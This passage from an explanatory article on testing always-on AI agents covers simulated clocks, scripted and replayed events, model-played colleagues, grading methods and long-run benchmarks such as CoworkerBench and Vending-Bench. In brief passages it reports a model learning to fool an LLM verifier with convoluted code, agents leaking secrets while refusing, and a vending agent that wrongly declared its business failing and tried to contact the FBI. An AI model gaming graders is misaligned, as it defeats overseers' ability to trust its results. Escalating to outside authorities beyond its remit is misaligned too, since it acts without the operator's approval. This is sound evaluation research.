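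Advancing the clock by a fixed amount per turn removes that doubt, but a turn is not a natural unit of work. A second agent might answer the client in seven turns of five seconds each. It would be ready after 35 real seconds, far sooner than the first agent, but at 30 simulated seconds per turn it would miss the deadline.

| Rule | Five turns of 50 seconds | Seven turns of 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
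| World stands still | 0 s, on time | 0 s, on time |
| Clock moves only when the agent waits | 0 s, on time | 0 s, on time |
| Real time | 250 s, late | 35 s, on time |
| Real time, eight times as fast | 2,000 s, late | 280 s, late |
| Latency charged as measured | 250 s, late | 35 s, on time |
| 30 seconds per turn | 150 s, on time | 210 s, late |
| Flow during work, jump when idle | 250 s, late | 35 s, on time |

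Advancing the clock by a fixed amount per turn matters little when every model runs in the same harness with the same tools, as in CoworkerBench. It matters more when comparing harnesses. On the 40-day scenario, Jung and colleagues found that Hermes made two to four times as many model calls per round as Claude Code, for every model they reached through a provider. With a fixed amount per turn, the clock would move two to four times as far for Hermes for the same work, whether or not a user would notice any delay.

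Real time can still affect scores when the simulated clock moves by fixed amounts. Barres and colleagues stop each run after two hours of wall-clock time, so a very slow agent can lose marks for being slow. Of 5,947 graded runs, 21 reached that limit, and 18 of those failed.

As a compromise, the tester can advance the clock according to the length of the model's output. If the clock moves one second for every 50 tokens (the word fragments a model produces), a turn of 2,500 tokens takes 50 simulated seconds, whether the server is busy or idle. Long reasoning then takes simulated time, and the tester can recompute the clock from the transcript. But models produce tokens at different speeds, so a single rate makes slow models look faster than they are. CoworkerBench can advance the clock by output tokens or by measured latency, but Barres and colleagues leave both options off when they compare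 models, because otherwise each model would face a different day.

The length of the agent's deadlines is probably the best guide to how the clock should move. Much of an always-on agent's work is due within hours, and a few minutes of thinking rarely change the outcome. For comparing two versions of an agent on such work, it is reasonable to move the clock by a fixed amount while the agent thinks, or even to stop it. If the agent has to answer a waiting customer or react to a price, the tester should move the clock by the agent's real latency, preferably measured on the servers it will run on in use, and repeat the runs to see how much the results vary. Running the same scenarios with latency removed, as *Gaia2* did, then shows whether an agent fails because it is slow or because it misjudges the time.

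A tester who advances the simulated clock by a fixed amount each turn can still record how long each turn really took. In the example, the log would show that a reply that met its 180-second deadline on the simulated clock really took 250 seconds. The tester can't substitute the real times afterwards, because a later reply might have changed what the client did next, but can use the log to find the scenarios to rerun on a clock that advances by the real time each turn takes.

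## Where do the messages and events of a simulated day come from?

Suppose an agent emails a supplier at 10:00 to ask whether Thursday's delivery can move to Friday. The simulated clock can jump to the time of the reply, but the tester still has to provide the reply. The tester can write it in advance, take it from a recording of real events, have a language model play the supplier, or have a model generate the email tool's output. The choice affects how well the reply fits the agent's question and whether the agent would get the same reply in another run.

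### Scripts and event graphs

The simplest script is a list of messages with fixed times. It would deliver the supplier's answer at 10:40 even if the agent never asked. *ARE* avoids this by arranging events in a graph. An arrow from event A to event B means B can happen only after A has. If several arrows lead to B, all the events they come from must happen first. The arrows can't form a loop, because no event in the loop could start. Branches that don't depend on each other run in parallel.

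In the example, an arrow would lead from the agent's email to the supplier's answer, with a 40-minute delay. The author could add a warehouse notice that goes out only after both the supplier's answer and the morning stock count. If the agent doesn't write to the supplier, neither the answer nor the notice arrives, but the stock count still happens.

Some events only check the state of the apps. A conditional event checks at regular intervals whether something is true. For example, it can ensure that a cab company cancels a ride only if the agent has booked one. A validation event can end the run as a failure if the agent hasn't booked the ride within 30 seconds of the user's request.

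These dependencies let the author test whether an agent changes its plans when it should. In one *Gaia2* task, the user wants to view a property with a friend, and the agent must rebook if the friend suggests another property or time. The friend replies only after the agent has acted on the original plan. Scripts are also repeatable, because the environment behaves the same way each time it runs with the same starting state and random seed.

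Writing scenarios by hand takes a lot of work. For each *Gaia2* scenario, one person writes the task and a graph of the correct solution. Two others work out their own solutions without seeing the earlier ones, and a fourth person compares all three. The researchers then run models on the scenario, since a task that no model ever passes may be impossible. The resulting scenarios mostly last minutes. Templates with blanks for names and dates can produce scenarios too long to reasonably write by hand, but *ARE* warns that agents may do well on templates and still struggle with tasks that people write.

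A script also has no reply to a question its author didn't expect. If the agent offers the supplier a choice of Friday or Monday, the prepared answer "Yes, that works" doesn't pick a day. The author can prepare alternatives, but two possible replies at each of ten exchanges, each depending on everything before it, make 1,024 different conversations.

### Which events the agent hears about

An event can change the agent's surroundings without the agent knowing. In *ARE*, the tester decides which events also notify the agent. At the low notification level, only the user's messages do. The medium level adds emails, chat messages and calendar events, and the high level adds all other events, such as new products in a shopping app. *Gaia2* normally uses the medium level.

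The level can change what a scenario tests. In one example, the agent has asked the user's mother for a streaming password in a chat app and must forward it to the father as soon as it arrives. The agent looks for her answer in the chat app, but she sends it by email. At the medium level, the agent gets a notification about the email and forwards the password. At the low level, the agent would have to think of checking the inbox. The high level makes it harder for the agent to pick out what matters. To predict how an always-on agent will behave in use, the tester should choose the level closest to what the real product will deliver.

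*Gaia2* can also add irrelevant events, such as messages from other people. In the noisy version of its tasks, about ten of these events happen at random every minute, and tool calls fail with a default probability of 0.1.

### Replaying real weeks

Nobody has to invent real events, and they contain details that no author would think of. Jin and colleagues built ReLiveGym from timestamped public records: news articles from the web archive Common Crawl, minute-by-minute prices from the prediction market Polymarket, prices from three exchanges, company filings with the US financial regulator, and Reddit threads. These records also contain the outcomes, so a program can grade a forecast or an alert without anyone writing the correct answer.

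A replay needs accurate timestamps. If an article is dated a few hours too early, the agent sees the news before it broke. Jin and colleagues therefore work out each publication time from both the publisher's date and the time the archive collected the page. Reddit threads keep growing, so an agent that opens a thread two hours after the first post sees only the comments from those two hours. One task is to identify threads that will have at least 50 comments after a day, which would be trivial if the agent could see the finished thread.

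A model's training data may include events that the tester has hidden from the agent's tools. For example, a model trained on text from May 2026 may recall the result of an April election instead of forecasting it. Jin and colleagues use only data from after 1 March 2026, which is later than the known training cutoffs of the eight models they tested. This won't work for new models trained on text from that spring. The researchers have released their data pipeline so that testers can build replays from later weeks. But to compare a new model with an old one, the tester then has to run the old one again on those weeks.

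Recorded events also come at their natural rate, which can be slow. Jin and colleagues counted 88 price moves abrupt enough to matter across three four-week periods with eight prediction markets each, or about one per market per week. A rare emergency may not appear in the recording. The researchers therefore add invented events to some replays. In one task, the agent reports prices every hour for two weeks while the data sources have nine incidents modeled on the exchanges' public records of past problems. In another, which uses real recorded prices, the agent looks after a brokerage account with 29 invented trades.

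A replay's main weakness is that it can't respond to the agent. This matters little in ReLiveGym, where the agent mostly watches, forecasts and reports. Even in the brokerage task, the agent doesn't make the trades, so nobody would expect prices to react to it. But if a user traded heavily on one of the agent's alerts, the real price might move, while the replayed price would stay as recorded.

In an office, the messages that arrive depend on what the agent does. Suppose a tester records an employee's email for a week and replays it to an agent that takes over the job. On Monday the employee asked the supplier for a Friday delivery, and 40 minutes later the supplier agreed. The replay delivers that same reply even if the agent asks for Wednesday or doesn't write at all. Each difference between the agent's choices and the employee's makes the rest of the recording fit less well, so by Thursday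 the agent may be reading complaints about mistakes it didn't make.

### Language models as colleagues

A language model that plays the supplier can answer whatever the agent asks. Barres and colleagues use language models this way in CoworkerBench, where an average task has about five simulated people. But a model's replies may also spoil the test. For example, a simulated manager who is supposed to withhold approval might give in after one polite request.

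In one task, the agent is a financial analyst who must finish a slide deck for the board by 16:00. The head of marketing wants the agent to say that a figure on the company dashboard is wrong and change it before she writes to the chief executive at 10:00. She outranks the agent but has no authority to give it orders. The only colleague who knows what the figure includes is in a meeting until 11:00, when he explains that the figure is right. The task tests whether the agent can resist pressure while it waits for the facts. It works only if the head of marketing applies the pressure and the colleague stays unavailable until 11:00.

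A task's author gives each colleague a character and instructions for the day, which the model playing the colleague reads. The author also writes rules that this model never sees, for example that a colleague never agrees before 10:30 to leave the dashboard unchanged. After the run, another model compares what the colleague did with the rules. The author also lists the colleague's moves, which are actions the colleague starts without waiting for the agent. About a third of the benchmark's 422 moves use fixed words, including both of the marketing head's demands. The model playing the colleague chooses its own words for the other moves and for every reply.

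When the agent's email reaches a colleague, the simulator schedules a turn for the moment when the colleague would notice it. If more messages arrive before then, the colleague handles them all in that turn. The model playing the colleague reads the new messages and a record of its earlier turns, then decides whether to answer and what to say. It can't send the answer itself, so it passes the text to the simulator, which addresses and delivers it.

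### Two guarantees

Barres and colleagues show that this arrangement has two useful properties, which they call bounded activation and script invariance.

Bounded activation limits how often the colleagues can act. Without a limit, two language models could answer each other's emails indefinitely, and the simulated day would never move on. In CoworkerBench, a colleague gets a turn only when something the agent sends or changes reaches them, or when the script calls on them. A message from another colleague doesn't give them a turn. Each of the agent's messages can give each recipient at most one turn, and each scripted move happens at most once. If the agent's messages prompt nine turns and the script contains four moves, the colleagues can have at most 13 turns. The tester can also trace every turn back to the agent or the script.

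Script invariance means that the same actions by the agent, at the same simulated times and with the same immediate results, always lead to the same scripted events. Only the agent's actions move the clock, and a scripted event begins either at a set time or in response to something the agent does. A colleague's messages therefore can't start, delay or cancel a scripted event. If the head of marketing answers more sharply in one run than in another, she still sends her demand at 09:45 in both.

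Two simulated days with the same script can still turn out differently. A sharper reply may lead the agent to make a different choice, and a colleague's silence may keep it waiting longer. But the tester can rule out a change in how the script responds to the agent, because that was the same both times.

### Discarding a day that went wrong

A run can still depart from the script. A model may reword a line it was supposed to send exactly, or a technical fault may make a colleague miss a turn. After each run, software checks for these faults and for scripted events that should have happened but didn't. If it finds any, Barres et al. discard the run and try again.

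They do this because a failed script can make a score misleadingly high or low. If the head of marketing never makes her demands, an agent that leaves the figure alone passes without facing any pressure. If the 11:00 explanation never arrives, the agent may fail because it lacks information it had no way to get.

Discarding runs could introduce its own bias. An agent that writes confusing emails might cause its simulated colleagues to depart from their scripts more often, and the tester would then discard that agent's worst days. This seems to be a small problem in CoworkerBench. In a separate study of 810 runs, Barres et al. discarded only three because of a simulated colleague. In two of them, a colleague failed to send a fixed line word for word, and in the third, the simulator lost some colleague turns.

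These checks don't cover the unscripted part of the conversation. The hidden rules are needed because a colleague can send every fixed line correctly and still give in too early in a reply. When a colleague breaks a rule in a way that could affect the grading, the researchers flag the run but keep it. They found such breaks in 23 of the study's 798 graded runs (2.9%), although the model that looks for them couldn't reach a verdict on every run. The affected check failed in 12 of the 23 runs and passed in 11. Excluding all 23 changed each agent's pass rate by at most 0.6 percentage points. Ten of the 23 runs came from a single task, so an unclear role may have contributed as much as an unreliable model.

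### Changing the model behind the colleagues

The 810 runs were mainly meant to test whether an agent's score depends on which model plays its colleagues. Normally DeepSeek V4.1 Flash plays all of them. Barres et al. chose it because it is fast, cheap and open, which makes it easier for others to reproduce the results. They ran three agents three times on each of 30 tasks with each of three models playing the colleagues: DeepSeek, Kimi K3.1 and Astra 6.2.

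Changing the model that played the colleagues did not significantly change any agent's pass rate, and Astra 6.2 was the best agent in all three settings. Agents also did no better when their own model played the colleagues.

The study was too small to show that the choice is harmless. The 95% confidence intervals for the changes extended 6.5 to 13.6 percentage points on either side of the estimates, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of several points. For comparison, only 10.8 points separate the two best agents on the full benchmark.

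The largest change was for Kimi K3.1 as the agent, which passed 28.9% of its runs with DeepSeek colleagues and 14.4% with Kimi colleagues. But in a separate set of runs on the same tasks, again with DeepSeek colleagues, it passed only 16.7%, so repeating the runs made nearly as much difference as changing the colleagues.

The swap may have affected which tasks an agent passed more than how many. DeepSeek's task-by-task pass rates correlated at 0.84 between two sets of runs with the same colleagues, but at only 0.47 between runs with DeepSeek colleagues and runs with Kimi colleagues. A tester comparing two versions of an agent should therefore keep the colleagues' model fixed and be cautious about conclusions from a single scenario. Swapping models also can't reveal a fault that all the models share, such as being more patient than real people.

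### Letting a model invent the tools' replies

Even with simulated colleagues, the tester has to build working copies of the apps. Kai's *You can't benchmark an AI maintainer* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. Kai's developers make an agent that maintains a codebase for months, using tools connected to databases, GitHub and payment services. Their simulator, mcp-sim, intercepts each tool call, and a small language model generates a plausible result based on the tool's source code. If the agent asks for a list of administrators, it gets believable names without any database running. A second model generates teammates' questions, bug reports and chatter. According to the developers, 30 simulated days take about 12 minutes, which is 3,600 times faster than real time.

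Having a model invent the replies takes little preparation, since the tester needs no test accounts or sample data. But an invented reply shows what the code is meant to return, while a real call might time out, lack permission or expose a bug. The replies also have to be consistent. If the agent creates a workspace and then lists all workspaces, the new one should appear, but a model that invents each reply separately may leave it out.

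The developers' experience is a useful warning, though it is a vendor's own account of its product. During the first simulated day, the agent made 27 calls to run code, 14 to the terminal and two to its memory. It made none to the 59 custom tools that the developers had built for it, and wrote Python scripts to do similar work instead. According to Kai's post, the tools were missing from the prompt because the harness step that should have found and added them at startup never ran in the simulated environment. Kai still presents this as an agent ignoring its own tools, although the agent had not been told about them.

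The developers fixed the problem in ten minutes and started tracking which tools the agent used. They credit the simulator with a discovery about the agent, but the fault they describe is in the simulated setup, and the post doesn't establish that the deployed agent had it too. A tester can guard against this mistake by comparing the simulation's prompt and tool list with the real product's before interpreting the agent's behavior.

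After the repair, another simulated day ended with nothing in the agent's memory. The developers rewrote the prompt to encourage the agent to take notes without forcing it to. They were willing to accept an empty memory on the first day if the agent had filled it by the seventh, but mcp-sim couldn't show whether that happened because every simulated day began with a clean state. Kai acknowledges that the simulator can't measure whether memory helps in the second week. Running thirty simulated days would only test the agent's first day thirty times, so even with a compression ratio of 3,600, the simulator can't show how the agent would behave after a month.

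The developers found another fault when they gave the agent a real programming task with real calls to its own tools, and simulated only outside services. The agent kept its session open during jobs that could take half an hour or more, when it should have scheduled a later check and ended the run. When a model simulates such a job, it can return a made-up result immediately, so the agent never has to decide how to wait.

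### Combining the sources

In May 2026, Kai announced plans for a benchmark that would adapt recorded events to the agent's actions. It would copy a real software project as it stood on a certain date and then replay the other contributors' later changes. If one of these conflicted with the agent's work, a language model would rewrite it to fit. Another model, playing the project's maintainer, would have access to the changes the real project had accepted and would comment on the agent's proposals without revealing them. Because the rewritten changes would no longer show what anyone actually did, this design would need the kind of checks that CoworkerBench applies to its colleagues.

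Testers can also choose a source for each event according to how much the agent could influence it. News and market prices can usually come from a recording. Events that the grading depends on, such as the marketing head's demands, should be scripted. Replies to the agent's messages need a simulated person, and invented tool replies are good enough for an early check that the agent chooses sensible tools. In the delivery example, the storm that closes the road on Thursday could come from a recording, the supplier's request for an extra fee from a script, and the supplier's replies during the haggling from a language model.

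## What should a set of scenarios contain, and how is each run graded?

Testers have to choose which days to simulate. Software reliability engineers start from an operational profile, which lists the ways a program will be used and how often each occurs. They test the common uses most, so that the failure rate in testing resembles the failure rate in actual use.

For an always-on agent, each entry in the list can be a type of day. Suppose the makers of an agent that manages a team's project go through 200 days of a customer's records and sort the days by the most unusual thing that happened on each. The numbers here are invented, but a real profile would have the same form.

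| Kind of day | Days in 200 | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 110 | Send reminders, update dates, answer questions |
| Quiet | 60 | Run its scheduled checks and contact nobody |
| Conflicting instructions | 14 | Find out who has the authority to decide |
| Restart | 8 | Resume without losing or repeating work |
| Missed scheduled job | 5 | Run the job late, or skip it if it no longer matters |
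| Clock or time-zone change | 2 | Run each job once, at the hour the user meant |
| Emergency | 1 | Warn the right person at once |

Restarts, missed jobs and clock changes are easy to forget because nobody in the customer's office causes them. To simulate a restart, the tester can kill the agent's process after it sends an email but before it records sending it. An agent that relies only on its own records will send the email again. If the computer was down all weekend, the agent may find three daily reminders waiting on Monday, but the client should get only one. In most of the United States, clocks jumped from 02:00 to 03:00 on 8 March 2026, so the scheduled time for a 02:30 job never occurred. On 1 November, the hour from 01:00 to 02:00 happened twice, so a job set for 01:30 could run twice.

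Scenarios with conflicting instructions are harder to write, because the agent must have some way to know whose instruction to follow. In CoworkerBench, 68 of the simulated people outrank the agent but are only allowed to make requests of it, not give it orders. An agent that assumes anyone senior has authority over it will treat those requests as orders.

A tester who drew 40 days at random from this profile would have an 82% chance of getting no emergency (0.995 to the 40th power). Testers therefore usually include rare days more often than they occur in the profile, and must weight the results by real frequency before quoting an overall pass rate.

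### From the logs or by hand

Jain, in *How we evaluate AI agents across 1,000+ production scenarios*, describes a test set for agents that do about 200,000 runs a week, processing invoices, reconciling accounts and handling homeowners' service requests. The engineers turn every branch of the agents' written operating procedure into a test case. They also group real runs by what happened in them, which turned up cases that the procedure didn't cover. For instance, 12% of service requests concerned a repeat problem at the same property.

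The engineers deliberately include more hard cases than real traffic contains. When they added rejected invoices, amounts close to the approval limit and vendors that were difficult to match, one model's pass rate fell from 91% to 80%. Jain calls the 91% misleading, but the 80% doesn't reflect what customers would experience either. If most real invoices are simple, the pass rate on real traffic could be closer to 91%. The engineers could calculate it by weighting each group's pass rate by how often that group occurs in real runs.

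Logs contain only what has already happened, and a new product has no logs. These scenarios also each start in a fresh session, so they don't test memory.

A person writing scenarios can include an emergency that has never happened, but may choose scenarios for their difficulty. For CoworkerBench, Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, and all four had failed 46 of the final 100 tasks. This makes the benchmark good at telling models apart, but its pass rate doesn't estimate how many ordinary workdays would go well. For an agent already in use, it makes sense to take the quiet and ordinary days from logs and write the rare ones by hand.

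### When the right act is to do nothing

On a quiet day, an agent should contact nobody, but an agent that has crashed also contacts nobody and would pass the test. Each scenario that checks whether the agent stays quiet therefore needs a companion scenario in which the agent needs to act.

In 20 of SentinelBench's 100 tasks, called "no-operation" tasks, the event the agent is watching for never happens. In one, the agent must like a new song if its lyrics mention "tangerine", but no such song appears. Another task is worded the same way except that the word is "subway", and a song that mentions it does appear. The agent passes a no-operation task only if it is still watching when the simulation ends.

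Maldaner and colleagues added these tasks to close a loophole. In 38 of the other tasks, the agent only has to report an event, and it passes if it does so at any time after the event happens. An agent that always reported the event nine and a half minutes into a ten-minute task would pass nearly all of them without looking at the page.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 19 of the 20 no-operation tasks when it had a tool that watched the page for it, but only 14 when it had an ordinary sleep timer. In the logs, it sometimes stopped watching early and correctly reported that it had found nothing. The grading treats this like a false alarm, but testers should count the two separately, because a false alarm might make somebody sell shares, whereas after an abandoned watch nobody hears about the event if it comes later.

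The much older GPT-4o passed all 20 no-operation tasks with the sleep timer. But it passed only 14% of the tasks that required it to act in the application, so its perfect score is poor evidence of good judgment.

In an office, an agent more often has to refrain from one action while carrying out others. CoworkerBench has 162 checks that require such restraint (28.6% of the total), spread over 78 tasks. Those tasks also require the agent to act, so an agent that did nothing would fail all of them. The best agent, Astra 6.2 at its highest reasoning effort, failed 14.2% of the restraint checks and 5.5% of the checks that required an action.

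Averaged over eleven models, agents passed 92.8% of the checks they could meet alone with what they had been given, but only 61.3% of those that required discretion or fairness toward other people. When they failed the second kind, the most common mistake was to give away a secret in the wording of their refusal to share it. Professionals who did some of the same workdays scored 26 percentage points below the average agent on the first kind of check and about the same on the second.

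A more capable model won't necessarily be better at keeping confidences. Across 15 models, a general index of capability had a correlation of 0.30 with success on the checks for keeping confidences, compared with 0.87 for success on all the other checks. There were 36 checks for keeping confidences, and people and the automatic grader disagreed about them more than about the rest.

### Querying the final state

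The easiest way to grade a run is to check its final state. When a SentinelBench task ends, a database query checks whether, for example, the agent has applied for both new programming jobs. The query returns the same answer every time and passes the agent however it reached the right result.

A query of the final state can miss mistakes that the agent later repaired. If the agent books a meeting in the wrong week and then moves it, the final calendar is correct, though the guests may have received two invitations. The query also doesn't cover what the agent told the user unless the tester stores the message and checks it. In SentinelBench's reporting tasks, an agent that missed the event and gave up afterwards would pass, because its report came after the event.

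### Comparing actions with a reference

*Gaia2* grades the actions that change something, such as sending an email or deleting an event, and ignores reading and searching. Each scenario's author supplies a reference, which is the shortest set of state-changing actions that completes the task.

Suppose the user wants a delivery moved. The agent should email the supplier and, once the supplier agrees, change the calendar and tell the client. The grading program, which the researchers call a verifier, then works as follows:

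1. It counts the agent's state-changing actions by tool. The agent must have used each tool exactly as often as the reference does.
2. It pairs each reference action with one of the agent's. Details such as the recipient's identifier must match exactly, while a language model decides whether free text, such as the body of the email, is equivalent.
3. It checks the order. The agent may change the calendar before or after telling the client, but must do both after emailing the supplier.
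4. It checks the timing of any action that the scenario says must happen at a certain moment.

The run passes if every reference action finds a partner.

The researchers tested the verifier on 450 runs that people had labelled by hand. It matched the human labels on 98% of them, while a language model judging the runs by itself matched on 72%. The gap in precision was larger, because 99% of the runs the verifier passed were labelled successes, compared with 53% of the runs the model passed, which means almost half of those were failures.

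This method works well for testing restraint, because a single unrequested email makes the counts differ and fails the run. It also catches an agent that books a meeting in the wrong week and later moves it. But it accepts only one set of actions, so an agent fails if it sends the correct message through a different chat app or adds a harmless reminder to the calendar. Longer simulated periods can be handled in more acceptable ways, so exact matching seems better suited to short episodes than to whole weeks.

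An agent can also learn to fool the part of the verifier that uses a language model. When the researchers used an early version of the verifier to reward a model during training, the model learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code, which led the verifier to pass them by mistake. The researchers solved the problem by adding a check on the style of the answer.

### Model judges, and people to check them

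Some requirements depend on what a sentence means. For example, a text search for dates could not enforce the rule against unapproved offers at CoworkerBench's television station, because it would match both an offer of Thursday and a statement that Thursday is unavailable.

Barres and colleagues therefore use a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as the judge. It rules on each check separately and can answer "undecidable". It must quote its evidence, and ordinary code confirms that the quotes exist. Each check comes with examples of what to accept and what to reject, about a dozen in all.

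Human reviewers who graded the same checks without seeing the judge's answers agreed with the judge 93.1% of the time and with each other 90.4% of the time. But agreement is easy to reach when agents pass most checks. The judge passed 29.5% of the checks that a reviewer failed.

An error on a single check can change the verdict on a whole day, because a run passes only if it passes every check. After discussion, two reviewers agreed on every check in 150 runs. The judge had passed 73 of those runs, but the reviewers failed eight of these (11%). The reviewers also failed every run that the judge had failed, so the benchmark's pass rates may be somewhat too high.

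Without the written checks, model judges did far worse. Five models each read 446 runs and judged whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of them flagged only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. The judges approved both of the failed days at the television station in all 30 readings, and one judge's stated reason was that the agent had the authority to schedule the slot. Three of the five were also 24 to 33 percentage points less likely to catch a failure when the agent ran on the same model as the judge.

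Jain's team had the opposite problem, because its first judge failed agents for taking steps out of order, such as looking for duplicate invoices before verifying the vendor. The engineers told the next version to assume success unless the outcome was clearly wrong, even if the agent had skipped a step marked "MANDATORY". Jain says false failures fell, but the article doesn't compare the new judge with human graders, so it is hard to know how many real failures it misses. Judging by outcome is particularly risky when testing restraint, because the judge could pass an agent that paid a valid invoice without the required approval.

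### Runs that must pass and runs that must fail

A tester can find many grading faults before testing any agent. For each CoworkerBench task, the researchers wrote a reference run, a workday done correctly, and replayed it in the simulator. If this run fails any check, the task may be impossible or the grading wrong. They also wrote 690 deliberately wrong runs, about seven per task, each of which must fail the checks it was written to fail.

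In the television task's reference run, the agent tells the advertiser that the nine o'clock show is off and that the sales manager will call. In a wrong run, the agent promises a replacement next Thursday at 9:30, which the sales manager hasn't approved. If the grader passed both runs, its grades for real agents would be unreliable.

The check must also be fair, so every check in the benchmark cites at least one place where the agent could have learned what to do. In this case it is the advertiser's contract, which is among the agent's files and says that the sales manager arranges any replacement.

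Of the checks, 92.8% fail on at least one wrong run. The remaining 41 or so pass on every wrong run, so there is no evidence from these runs that they can fail. The wrong runs also contain only mistakes that somebody thought of.

For simpler tasks, software can generate such tests. Maldaner and colleagues confirmed automatically that each reporting task fails if the agent reports just before the event and passes if it reports after. Testers of an always-on agent could usefully add a run in which the agent does nothing for the whole period and another in which it sends an alert every hour. If either agent could pass the set of scenarios, the set needs more work.

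### Completion, speed, false alarms and cost

**Completion** can mean the share of checks passed or the share of days on which every check passed. On its three days at the television station, Astra 6.2 passed 9, 12 and 11 of the 12 checks, so it completed 89% of the checks (32 of 36) but only one of the three days. The share of days is usually the better guide for an agent that works unsupervised, because one unauthorized offer can outweigh eleven tasks done well.

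**Reaction time** is the time from the event to the agent's response. If a job appears 240 seconds into the task and the agent reports it at 292 seconds, the reaction time is 52 seconds. Maldaner and colleagues calculate reaction time only for successful tasks, so an agent that misses all the difficult events can appear quick. Testers should report reaction time next to the completion rate.

The share of **false alarms** depends heavily on how often the real event occurs. With the page-watching tool, GPT-5.4 passed 92% of the reporting tasks and failed 5% of the no-operation tasks. Suppose an agent catches real events and raises false alarms at those rates, and it watches for 100 things in a day, two of which occur. On average, it raises 0.92 × 2 = 1.84 correct alarms and 0.05 × 98 = 4.9 false ones, so about 73% of its alarms are false. The user would probably soon stop reading them. The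 5% is also very uncertain because it comes from one failure in 20 tasks. The true rate could be below 1% or as high as 25%.

**Cost** is easiest to compare per successful run:

cost per success = average cost of a run / pass rate.

At its highest reasoning effort, Astra 6.2 cost $2.28 per CoworkerBench run and passed 68.2% of runs, which comes to $3.34 per success. At low effort, it cost $0.43 per run and passed 55.1%, which comes to $0.78 per success. Low effort is much cheaper per success, but it fails 45 days in 100 instead of 32, and cost per success leaves out the harm from those failures, such as an angry customer.

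### Passing once and passing every time

Because results vary from run to run, testers repeat each scenario and report one of three figures. The figure pass@1 is the average pass rate on a single run. The share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in *k* runs is pass@k, and the share it solves in all *k* is pass^k. For example, suppose an agent attempts four tasks three times each:

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
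|---|---|---|---|
| Move a deadline | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Chase a late report | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Keep a secret | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Handle an outage | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Six of the 12 runs pass, so pass@1 is 50%. The agent solves three of the four tasks at least once, so pass@3 is 75%. It solves only one of them every time, so pass^3 is 25%.

The best measure depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. If a programmer can ask for three solutions and keep the one that works, pass@3 is reasonable. An always-on agent gets one attempt at each real day, and its emails go out as it works, so pass@1 and pass^k are more informative.

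Astra 6.2's main results on CoworkerBench cover the 94 tasks with three graded runs. It solved 47 of them in every run, 32 in only some runs, and 15 in none. This gives a pass@3 (solved at least once) of 84.0% and a pass^3 (solved every time) of 50.0%. For half of the 32 tasks it solved only sometimes, in at least one failed run the agent did something it was required not to do. Because there are so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for pass^3 runs from 40.4% to 59.6%.

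A tester can't calculate pass^3 from pass@1 alone. If Astra 6.2 had the same 68.2% chance on every task, it would solve about 32% of tasks (0.682³) in all three runs and about 97% in at least one. The real figures are closer together because some tasks are reliably easy for it and others reliably hard. The tester has to run each scenario several times to find the unpredictable ones.

The choice of measure can also change which model looks better. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on pass@3, solving 71.0% of the tasks at least once versus 69.0%. But Gemini solved 40.0% of the tasks every time, compared with 24.0% for Opus.

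## Which failures build up over many days, and can separate test days expose them?

A measure like pass^3 describes how an agent handles a day that always begins the same way, but an always-on agent begins each real day with a different history. On day 40 it has 39 days of notes, promises, habits and spending behind it, and some failures can happen only after that history has built up. Other failures can happen on the first morning, and a tester can look for those with short, separate days.

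An agent can fail more often in long runs without getting worse over time. If it has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake on any day, however long it has been running, it has a 26% chance of making at least one in 30 days (1 − 0.99³⁰). Separate test days measure such failures well, since 300 of them would contain about three serious mistakes. The unauthorized offer at CoworkerBench's television station is an example, because every workday in that benchmark starts afresh.

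A failure builds up if it depends on something that earlier days left behind. To check, the tester can run the same day many times from the state a long run reached and many times from a clean start. If the agent fails equally often from both, the earlier days didn't cause the failure.

Without that comparison, a falling score can be mistaken for a memory problem. Jung and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, through 30 simulated workdays in Claude Code, with and without a memory system named Hindsight. With Hindsight, the model passed 51.1% of rounds in the first 20 days and 16.0% in the last ten. With memory switched off, its pass rate fell from 37.4% to 9.2%. The last ten days are harder, and most of the drop would have happened without Hindsight.

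### A vending machine for a year

The best-known long simulation is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, a company that also has agents run real shops. Each agent got $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. The agent had to find suppliers, order by email, stock the machine and set prices. A language model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated each day's sales from the price, the weekday, the season and the weather. Each tool call advanced the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours. The run ended after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took five to ten real hours, and the longest reached simulated day 222.

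The models of early 2025 often broke down. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once, but its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 days, the agent treated an order as delivered before it had arrived. It couldn't restock the machine, concluded that the business was failing, and emailed an "Executive Team" for urgent help. It later announced that the business was closing. When the $2 fee kept being charged, it tried to contact the FBI.

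The first mistake in that run, misjudging a delivery, could have happened on any day. The collapse took longer to develop, because the false belief stayed in the transcript and the agent based later decisions on it. Separate test days would have shown a few misjudged deliveries but missed the collapse. The agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and when that window filled.

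Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lengthens the run to a simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. Suppliers may now cheat or go out of business, deliveries may arrive late, and customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, at $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports tests from the same month, in which GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 placed 12th in November. It bargained weakly and its orders were too small to earn wholesale prices. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, far more than any of these models made.

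In the 2025 study, every model used its tools much less after about 120 days, but Andon Labs reports that today's top models work at a steady rate all year. Those models also buy stock at good prices. A tester could measure bargaining in one simulated morning, so a good part of a year-long score may reflect a short-term skill used several hundred times. Losses from bad bargaining do compound, because an agent with less cash can buy less stock, but an agent can bargain badly without a long history.

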